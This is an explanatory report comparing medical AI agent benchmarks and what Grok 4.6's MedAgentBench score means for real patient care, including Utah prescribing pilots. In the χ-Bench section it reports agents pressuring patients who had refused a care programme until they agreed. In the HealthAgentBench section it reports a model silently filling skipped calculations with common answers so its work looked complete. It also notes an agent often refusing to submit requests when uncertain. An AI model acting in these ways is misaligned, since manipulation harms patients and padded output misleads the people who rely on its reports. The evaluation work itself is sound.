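| Grok 4.20 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 16.7 |

Grok 4.20, which is older than Grok 4.6 despite its number, came last of the twelve. It succeeded in 16 of 300 attempts and passed all three runs on only one task.

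The published averages are also consistent with GPT-5.5 completing 28 tasks in all three runs, 34 in one or two, and 38 in none, which would mean its success varied between runs on about a third of the tasks.

GPT-5.5 searched the record more than the Claude models did, and Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues suggest that this kept its answers more consistent with the patient's data. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record. For example, it said a patient was not taking a type of stomach drug that the record listed. But more searching is not enough by itself, since Kimi K2.6 made as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks.

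### One task from each test

MedAgentBench's potassium task is one of its most complex. Here it is beside a PhysicianBench task about adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of the hormone cortisol.

| | Potassium task (MedAgentBench) | Adrenal task (PhysicianBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Check potassium and replace it if low | Decide whether a patient's hormone replacement is adequate, given new symptoms |
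| Information needed | One test result, with the search code supplied | Diagnoses, drugs, hormone results, blood pressure and heart rate |
| Medical decision | The prompt supplies the threshold and dosing rule | The agent must identify the type of disease and propose a dose |
| Orders | A drug and a blood test, if potassium is low | A cardiology referral |
| Written answer | The potassium level | A plan covering treatment, follow-up and what to do if symptoms persist |
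| Grading | Fixed rules for the answer and orders | Six checkpoints, marked by code and an AI judge |

The patient in the adrenal task is a 69-year-old woman who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day, the low end of the usual range. She reports fatigue, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. According to the reference solution, her adrenal glands are underactive because her pituitary gland stimulates them too little, after long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids. The diagnosis code in her record does not specify the cause, so the agent has to work it out.

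Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and test results. It concluded that she had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail, because she had a high level of renin, a substance involved in blood pressure control. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that acts like the hormone aldosterone. But she still made aldosterone, and the agent had retrieved a result that showed this. Fludrocortisone can also raise blood pressure, and hers had already reached 164/86.

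The agent also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered one. It passed two of the six checkpoints, according to the PhysicianBench website. The potassium task requires no diagnosis, so a model could not make the same error there.

### How much of the difficulty comes from strict grading?

PhysicianBench has an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, so small error rates add up. If an agent passes each checkpoint with probability q, and the checkpoints are independent, it completes a typical task with probability

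q^6.7

An agent that passed 95.9% of checkpoints, the same figure as Grok 4.6's MedAgentBench score, would complete about 76% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's 46.3% task completion rate would correspond to passing 89% of checkpoints.

Failures cluster in some tasks. *MedHarnessBench* reran the test in October 2026 and also scored parts of tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 80.1% on the parts but scored 38.0% on whole tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 78.1% on the parts and scored 17.0% on whole tasks. The two models did similar amounts of the work correctly, but Claude Sonnet 5's omissions were probably spread over more tasks.

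This strictness is reasonable, since a plan with the right diagnosis but a missing referral can still harm a patient. But a failed task need not contain a dangerous error, and most failures are less serious than the adrenal case. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found few wrong conclusions. More often, the agent reached roughly the right conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

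Across the twelve models, half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 19% involved orders, and only 12% involved finding data. These shares partly reflect how many checkpoints of each type the test contains. The most common problem with orders was the one in the adrenal case, where the agent described the right action in its notes but never carried it out. MedAgentBench gives a model little opportunity to forget an order like this because its tasks are short and each gives a single instruction.

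### Insurance rules and irreversible steps

Much work with medical records is administrative. In the United States, doctors often need an insurer's approval before treatment, called prior authorization, and staff have to gather evidence from the record to get it. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), also written CHI-Bench, tests agents on this work. The team includes staff of Actava AI, the company that trained Cura 1T, and researchers from universities, health systems and other companies.

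A third of the 75 tasks involve requesting prior authorization, a third involve reviewing such requests for the insurer, and a third involve care management, in which a nurse contacts a patient and writes a care plan. The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications with 87 tools. It has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, medical criteria and insurance policy, and must find the rules that apply to its case. It may also have to talk to a simulated patient or doctor. It cannot correct a step after submitting it or a case after passing it on.

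The agent must satisfy both a program that checks the final state of the simulation and an AI judge that grades the reasoning and documents. The team tested 30 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task.

| Model and harness | Prior authorization | Insurer's review | Care management | Overall pass@1 | Overall pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 18.7% |
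| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 24.4% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.3, OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.0% | 16.0% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.3, OpenClaw | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.3, another predecessor of Grok 4.6, scored between 0.4% and 5.8% in four harnesses, none of them made by its developer. The leading Claude and GPT models ran in their own developers' harnesses. This difference does not explain the whole gap, because in the same harness, OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 17.3% and Grok 4.3 scored 0.4%.

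Claude Opus 4.6's first place in the table is less secure than it looks, partly because the original judge was also a Claude model. When Chen, Metelski and colleagues had GLM-5.2 mark the same attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%. A health worker reviewed nine of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and agreed with the Claude judge on 66 of 69 decisions. This supports the original marks, but the sample is small.

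Clinical or procedural misjudgements caused 35% of the failures. In another 23%, the agent never took a final step that the task required. In 337 failed attempts, an agent kept rewording or expanding the offer of a care programme until a patient who had refused said yes. These attempts would have passed a test that checked only whether the agent enrolled the patient.

Without the handbook's procedural part, GPT-5.5's score on the insurer's review fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. But in prior authorization, it did slightly better with neither the procedures nor the medical library than with only one of them. With only one, it checked so exhaustively that it often refused to submit the request when uncertain.

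Agents did much worse when they had more than one case to handle. Chen, Metelski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all 25 tasks of one type in a single session, and the two models' success rate averaged 3.8% across the three task types. The agents opened many cases, saved partial work and left most unfinished. In another experiment, one GPT-5.5 agent acted for the doctor and a second acted for the insurer. On the same 23 cases, the success rate was 30.4% with the doctor's agent alone and zero with both agents, although the paired version also required the insurer's agent to pass every check.

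HealthAdminBench, from a different group, tests similar work, but agents use ordinary screens instead of ready-made tools. In one example on Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* page, the agent opens a referral, checks whether the insurer requires prior authorization, records the answer and clears the referral from a worklist. *MedHarnessBench* reports 34.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 24.4% for GPT-5.5 on its 135 tasks. Steel.dev warns that Anthropic's own results are not comparable with the main leaderboard, partly because Anthropic gave its models written instructions for each website.

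### Searches that must miss nothing

MedAgentBench tasks usually specify which value to find, so the agent can stop searching once it finds that value. An agent that has to find every error in a database, or every important condition in a long record, has no similar way to tell when it has found them all.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests both kinds of search. A team at Microsoft Research released it in June 2026 and has since revised it with newer models. Its 75 tasks fall into nine categories, several of which involve scans or tissue slides, so the overall score covers much more than record work. Each agent had one attempt at each task.

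| Model | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 32.0% |

The test has only 75 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's score runs from about 25% to 46%, and its two-task lead over Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence that it is the better model. The 25-point rise from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 is much more substantial. Such a large gain between versions is a reason not to judge Grok 4.6 by the very low scores of Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3.

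In the eight auditing tasks, the team planted errors in real patient data, such as impossible vital signs or conflicting personal details. The agent had to find all the required errors in eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing four of the eight tasks.

A different category asks 51 specific questions about patient data, once spread over five tasks and once all together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41 correctly when they were spread out and 37 when they were together. Claude Opus 5 fell from 48 to 27. It skipped 24 of the calculations and filled the gaps with the most common answers from the training examples, so its answers would have looked complete to a user. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways, partly by dividing the work among several copies of itself.

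Tasks involving scans were harder still, and no agent completed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks. By contrast, every agent completed at least seven of the 11 tasks that involved building a statistical model to predict patients' outcomes.

Some of HealthAgentBench's difficulty comes from how Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed it. They dropped any category in which every agent passed every task and bundled questions so that one wrong answer fails the whole task. These choices make the test better at separating strong models, but its scores do not show how often agents fail at typical hospital work.

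The completeness of an answer is hard to grade against a real record because doctors may not have documented everything. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented patients. The Carnegie Mellon researchers turned medical exam preparation questions into records for 1,268 patients with 5,602 visits. They fixed each patient's conditions before a language model wrote the records, so they knew what a complete answer should contain. Ten physicians compared five of the records with five real ones and could tell them apart 53% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

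The researchers tested ten models, all older than Grok 4.6 and none made by Grok's developer. One task is to compile a patient's list of diagnoses from several visits. The F1 score combines the share of listed diagnoses that are correct with the share of true diagnoses that the model found, and gives serious conditions more weight. Kimi 2.5 did best with 0.73 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.3 with 0.70. Seven physicians scored between 0.21 and 0.89 on a small subset.

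Kimi's narrow lead may be partly due to the test's design, because the researchers also used Kimi 2.5 to extract the diagnoses from the exam questions and to write parts of the records. The phrasing it used and the conditions it prioritized could make the records easier for the same model to interpret.

Models found relevant passages fairly reliably, but the best score for summarising a whole record was 0.55. This score is hard to interpret because physicians averaged only 0.05 on the same measure, which suggests that long lists of findings score higher than the short summaries a doctor would write.

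Park and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they search for the evidence themselves. GPT-5.3 scored 0.71 on the diagnosis list when it was given the relevant parts of the record, and 0.84 when it worked as an agent with 13 search tools. On summaries, working as an agent lowered its score from 0.34 to 0.14. Searching seems to help when the task is to piece together evidence from many visits, and otherwise it mostly adds opportunities to fail.

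### Right diagnosis, wrong process

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra fell short on *KlinikeBench* (2026) mainly because of poor tool use, not a lack of medical knowledge. *KlinikeBench* tested 31 models on 333 tasks and scored their diagnoses, their use of tools and whether they asked the necessary questions. Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but met the strict standard for a whole task only 29.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra got 87.4% right and met the standard 24.3% of the time. Both asked nearly 90% of the necessary questions, but Claude Opus 5 scored 44.1% on tool use and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.3%.

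A sound process also includes recognising when the record cannot settle a question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) separately scores cases where the answer is yes, where it is no, where necessary information is missing and where the case is ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.2% on the "yes" cases but 60.9% on the ambiguous ones. It averaged 66.6%, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 70.3%.

### Does a high MedAgentBench score predict the others?

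Three models have scores on MedAgentBench, PhysicianBench and χ-Bench. The MedAgentBench scores come from Actava AI's tests of general models.

| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench | χ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% | 3.1% to 15.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench but 40 points behind it on PhysicianBench. Three models are too few to measure a correlation, and the PhysicianBench harness may not have suited Gemini. But Gemini's lead on MedAgentBench was larger than Grok 4.6's over GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not carry over to longer work in the same kind of record system.

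There are few newer results on these tests. The PhysicianBench website lists the same twelve models as the paper. *MedHarnessBench* adds Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 17.0% in its own harness and 22.0% in one designed for healthcare. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 45.0%, respectively. *MedHarnessBench* describes these as pass@3 scores, which normally count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Both GPT-5.5 scores are still below the 46.3% that Stanford measured on single attempts, so the harness or the grading must have differed.

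The record on χ-Bench is probably now higher than 28.0%. Backlist, a news aggregator, reports a new high by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code but does not give the score.

### Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's models on other medical tests

No public medical test besides MedAgentBench appears to include both Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest comparison is the *RealmPathology Benchmark*, which the company micro1 runs as its own test. An agent reads a real pathology report, which gives a specialist's findings from a tissue or cell sample, and writes an interpretation that other doctors could act on. The agent gains points for correct statements and loses points for claims or recommendations that the report does not support.

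| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.0% | 74.2% to 81.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 73.1% | 68.4% to 77.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 72.1% | 67.0% to 76.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.3% | 66.0% to 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.3% | 65.6% to 72.8% |

Grok 4.6 finished slightly ahead of two OpenAI models that are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the MedAgentBench ranking, but the gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error. The OpenAI models also ran without a tool for delegating work to copies of themselves. Claude Fable 5.1's 5.9-point lead over Grok 4.6 is statistically clear.

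The parts of this test that Grok 4.6 did well on resemble what MedAgentBench measures. It earned 92.8% of the points for restating facts from the report but 69.7% for explaining what they meant. It scored 65.0% on a small group of criteria that included stating uncertainty and staying within the task. It worked quickly, making 2.4 tool calls per report compared with 32.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Grok 4.7 trails GPT-5.6 Sol, however, on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test of written answers to clinicians' questions. AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* page, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5% and Grok 4.7 at 56.7%. Grok 4.6 would have to beat its own successor by almost four points to match GPT-5.6 Sol. The test does not involve operating a record system, so GPT-5.6 Sol could lead on it and still be worse at the tasks in MedAgentBench. The same limit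 applies to Mercor's *Best AI models for general practitioners*, in which Muse Spark 1.3 leads with 74.5% on 100 primary care reasoning tasks.

The best direct comparison of the two models comes from biology. After 1,716 runs on several biology benchmarks, LatchBio placed Grok 4.6 roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, at a much lower cost. It also found that Grok 4.6 sometimes wrongly concluded that it could not see its data, an error Grok 4.5 rarely made. In a hospital, an agent with this fault could report that a patient's results were unavailable when they were in the record.

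## What does the score say about use with real patients?

Grok 4.6's score is good evidence that the model can look up results and follow simple ordering rules when a clinician checks its work, but weak evidence that a hospital could let it act alone. MedAgentBench counts failures but does not measure how much harm they would do or how many a clinician would catch.

### Reasons to take the score seriously

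Hospitals have good reason to delegate the clerical work that MedAgentBench covers. Chen and colleagues report that administrative work takes up more than a third of physicians' time. An agent that gets 95.9% of routine requests right could save time even if a clinician approved every order, as long as checking an order is quicker than writing one.

Real record systems use FHIR, as MedAgentBench does, so the basic ability to find a result and write a valid order should carry over, though a hospital would still have to supply its own codes and permissions. These tasks are closer to daily work than answering exam questions.

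Third, Chen and colleagues wrote that agents in practice need "greater than 95% accuracy" to keep patients safe. Grok 4.6's score is about three tasks above that threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is just below it.

### Where the 95% line comes from

Chen and colleagues give no source or calculation for the figure. They name problems that higher accuracy should prevent, such as inappropriate medication orders and delayed treatment, but do not work out how many of these a 5% failure rate would cause. The figure is best read as a rule of thumb from a team that includes physicians.

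Even as a rule of thumb, a 95% threshold is too precise for a test of 300 tasks. Grok's score is 0.9 points above it, and the standard error of a single run is 1.1 points. Grok's true success rate on tasks like these could plausibly be from 94% to 98%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 92% to 97%, so the threshold does not separate the two models.

The score is especially uninformative about medication orders, the first problem on Chen and colleagues' list, because only three of the 300 tasks require one. An agent with a 37% chance of getting each order right would have a 5% chance of passing all three.

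Utah regulators have set stricter limits for a comparable job. The state has agreed to let a company called Legion use AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians do the review after the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%.

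The first stage allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a 4.1% failure rate would average about ten and have roughly a 2% chance of passing. This does not predict how Grok would do in Utah, because agreement with a physician is a different measure from success on MedAgentBench, and a renewal is a different task. But it shows that 95% is not a settled standard for medical AI.

### 41 failures in 1,000 requests

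An agent that scores 95.9% fails about 41 of every 1,000 requests. If failures are independent, the probability that five requests all succeed is 0.959^5, or about 81%.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 requests | Five in a row succeed | Twenty in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.0% | 50 | 77% | 36% |
| 95.9% | 41 | 81% | 43% |
| 98.0% | 20 | 90% | 67% |
| 99.0% | 10 | 95% | 82% |

At a 95.9% success rate, a doctor who gave the agent 20 requests a day would see at least one failure on most days. The difference between 95.0% and 95.9% would be hard to notice in practice.

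Grok's failures may well not be independent. If they all came from one of the ten task templates, Grok would fail 41% of requests of that type and none of the others. It would have only a 7% chance of getting five requests of that type all right.

The overall failure rate would also depend on the hospital's mix of requests. MedAgentBench gives each template an equal share of the tasks, but a real ward's requests don't divide so evenly. If the failure-prone type made up a quarter of the requests, about 100 in 1,000 would fail instead of 41.

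### How much harm would a failure do?

MedAgentBench counts a wrong dose and a misformatted answer as one failure each. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a missed ondansetron order counted the same as a misformatted −1, although a doctor would care far more about the missed order.

A hospital would want to know how many harmful errors reach patients. A simple way to estimate this is

harmful failures = requests × failure rate × share that could cause harm × share that nobody catches

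MedAgentBench measures only the failure rate. The other values in this table are invented, and all three rows assume 1,000 requests and a score of 95.9%.

| Failures that could cause harm | Failures that clinicians catch | Harmful failures that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | None | 21 |

The last row is 250 times the first. Halving the failure rate would matter far less than moving from one row to another.

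Clinicians' ability to catch errors is particularly uncertain. With a 4.1% failure rate, a clinician who reviewed every order would find about 23 of every 24 correct, which could make it hard to stay alert. A dose ten times too high is easy to spot, but a reviewer who sees only the proposed order cannot tell that the agent overlooked a more recent test result.

The kind of error an agent makes also matters. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent called MIRA would admit the right patients to hospital. MIRA was correct in 85% of 40 cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and all six of its errors were unnecessary admissions. An agent that was also correct in 85% of cases but sent home six patients who needed to stay would be much more dangerous.

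*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) makes a related argument about HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Among its mental health conversations, 26.8% concern postpartum depression, 4.5% concern suicidal crisis and 0.9% concern psychosis. A model could therefore handle psychosis badly and its average would hardly change. The paper recommends that developers report results by subject and type of failure, and compare them with human experts' results. For Grok 4.6, even a list of the roughly 12 failed tasks would help, because a physician could judge in an hour or so how many of the failures were dangerous.

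In *PLOS Medicine*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, propose grading how an agent reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. They suggest three measures:

- **Action appropriateness:** whether the agent takes a sensible step at the right time.
- **Process safety:** whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons not to give it.
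- **Resource stewardship:** whether it avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

MedAgentBench covers some of the first and third, because an agent fails if it orders a drug or test that the rule does not call for. It covers little of the second, because an agent that checked for a patient's existing potassium orders before prescribing more would get the same mark as one that didn't.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also want graders to accept a range of safe approaches, based on guidelines and expert consensus, because doctors often have several good options. This would make grading fairer but harder to automate, and would require simulated clinics and continuing work from experts. Their article argues for such benchmarks but does not include one.

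### What the benchmark's authors and SpaceXAI recommend

Members of the Stanford team see agents as assistants to clinicians. Kameron Black told Stanford HAI that the work convinced him AI "won't replace doctors anytime soon". He expects agents to be ready for basic "housekeeping" tasks sooner than people had thought, and considers real-world pilots feasible with careful design and consent. Before any pilots, he wants to know how often agents make errors and what kinds they make. Grok's score means it failed 4.1% of the tasks in this benchmark, but doesn't show what kinds of errors it made.

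Jonathan Chen argues that an agent that can enter orders directly has to meet a much higher standard than a chatbot. A January 2026 report he co-led on the state of clinical AI warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care (summarised in Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed*, 2026).

In the paper on the second version, Chen and colleagues want an agent to present new prescriptions and cancellations as recommendations, with a physician making the final decision. They also call for limits on what the agent may automate, logs of everything it does in the record, and monitoring for any decline in performance. They say a physician should check anything it learns from its mistakes. They suggest that agents could start by gathering relevant information for a doctor, reading records without being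 able to change them.

They also don't treat the highest score as the only goal. An agent that scores one percentage point lower but is much cheaper and faster might complete more work for the same money, if staff can handle the extra errors. By that reasoning, a hospital could sensibly choose between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on cost alone.

SpaceXAI states in the Grok 4.6 model card that the model is not intended for autonomous high-stakes decisions in medicine "without appropriate human oversight and domain-expert validation". The same sentence covers law, finance and safety-critical systems, so it is a general condition of use rather than a finding about Grok's medical ability. Under this condition, a hospital could have Grok draft orders for a doctor to approve, but could not let it prescribe potassium unsupervised, whatever its score on MedAgentBench.

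### An agent compared with physicians

A score of 95.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how clinicians would do on the same tasks, and there appears to be no published human score for MedAgentBench. Ferber and colleagues provide such a comparison for a different, much broader job.

MIRA worked through simulated emergency department visits based on the records of real patients at a Boston hospital. It questioned a patient played by an AI, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. It had 11 tools with more than 85,000 options in total, and a FHIR server carried out its requests within the simulation.

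Physicians worked through 311 of MIRA's cases under the same conditions. MIRA's diagnosis was correct in 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a second group, mostly doctors still in training. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. So on a harder task, a score well below Grok's 95.9% can still be better than a doctor's.

The comparison has several limits. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, but real emergency departments see far more variety, including many people with nothing serious. The simulated patient answered from a tidy written history. The physicians had to work in an unfamiliar interface, and ordered 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA ordered 51.1%. Registered researchers can access the records, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of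 them, although Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Their study does examine the details of prescriptions, which MedAgentBench barely tests. A physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients:

| Detail | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 457 | 11 |
| Unit | 460 | 8 |
| Frequency | 464 | 4 |
| Route, such as oral or intravenous | 453 | 15 |

Each detail was right at least 96% of the time, but the four rows contain 38 errors in total. In a separate safety check of 56 cases, the physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. This is encouraging, but with only 56 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be about 5%.

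Despite these results, Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start by using MIRA for narrow, frequent tasks under a physician's review, such as checking which drugs a patient already takes or drafting requests to other departments. These tasks resemble the clerical work in MedAgentBench. The researchers do not recommend letting MIRA run an emergency department, and they call for studies that follow its use with real patients.

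### From exams to practice

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested practice and three tested both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but 45% to 69% on practical ones. The review concluded that letting such systems work autonomously was not yet justified.

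The highest score in the practical range was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's 69.67% on MedAgentBench. Grok 4.6's 95.9% is above even the exam results, so the gap between exam and practical scores has closed on this one benchmark, but it remains on other practical tests. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92% on medical exams, but the best one scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, a Mass General Brigham benchmark built from real clinical text. The longer tests of record work show similar results.

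The existence of the gap matters more than its size, because a multiple-choice exam and an all-or-nothing order test use different scales, and developers can make a benchmark as hard as they like. Better harnesses have also raised MedAgentBench scores without making medicine any easier to practise. A model's score on either test is therefore a poor guide to whether it is ready for patients.

Researchers rarely test language models on real patient care. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier review of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Another review found just four peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical workflows.

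### Trials in working clinics

No published trial appears to have tested an agent that places orders by itself in a live hospital record. The closest trials tested tools that advise clinicians or search records for them.

The largest trial took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. A language model checked clinicians' notes as they typed and flagged possible problems with a diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians decided whether to act on the warnings. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

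According to epocrates, a medical reference service, reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool rated its users' notes as more complete, their diagnoses as more appropriate and their treatment plans as sounder. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

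Treatment failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement. If the groups were equal in size and each patient's result was independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be from about 0.4 points in the tool's favour to 0.8 points against it, so a small benefit is still possible. The trial is still a good reason not to infer better health from better performance on paper. MedAgentBench is less direct evidence about patients than the Kenyan reviewers' judgments, because it measures the agent's paperwork in a simulation.

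*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool tested at Duke University that searches a patient's record and summarises what it finds. The randomised trial had 20 participants in seven specialties and used 200 structured cases. Scout's work is similar to MedAgentBench's query tasks, but it also links each claim to its source in the record so that a clinician can check it. These links are meant to help a busy reader tell a right answer from a wrong one, which MedAgentBench does not test.

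Commercial products also keep a clinician in charge of orders. Oracle Health's agent listens to an appointment and drafts orders for tests, drugs and referrals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. A physician then reviews and approves them. For a product like this, a score such as Grok's would measure how many drafts need correcting.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

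Utah has gone further by letting AI issue some prescriptions before a physician has seen them. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The patient uploads photographs and answers medical questions, and the AI chooses from eight creams and gels. Its instructions exclude severe acne, and it refers concerning cases to a human clinician.

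Oversight loosens in stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

Nolla's AI system for prescribing acne treatments agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. That figure is close to Grok's score on MedAgentBench. Nolla's pilot still started with a physician checking every prescription, even though the treatments are mild and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

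Throughout the pilot, the company must also report harmful events to the state within 24 hours and track how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The agreement also says that the state is not endorsing the technology.

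Critics think the state is moving too fast. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, and doubted they could meet the standards required of humans. In a letter about Utah's earlier pilots, the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

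If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as six in 1,000. If they then checked only 10% of prescriptions, they would find common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. They would see an error that affects 4% of prescriptions about four times in every 100 they checked. They would see an error that affects one in 1,000 only about once in every 10,000 prescriptions written, unless a patient reported it first.

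In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has had the state's permission since January 2026 to use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of objection, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

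After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every Doctronic renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents by then, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic graded the risk of each disagreement between its AI and the clinicians, and reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Grok's score lacks this information about risk, which Doctronic needed real cases and human reviewers to produce.

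A hospital could introduce an agent like Grok 4.6 in similar stages, starting with lookups and then adding orders that a doctor approves. If the hospital then stopped checking each order, it would have less room for error than Nolla. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin, but the wrong dose of potassium can disturb the heartbeat before anyone reviews a monthly sample.
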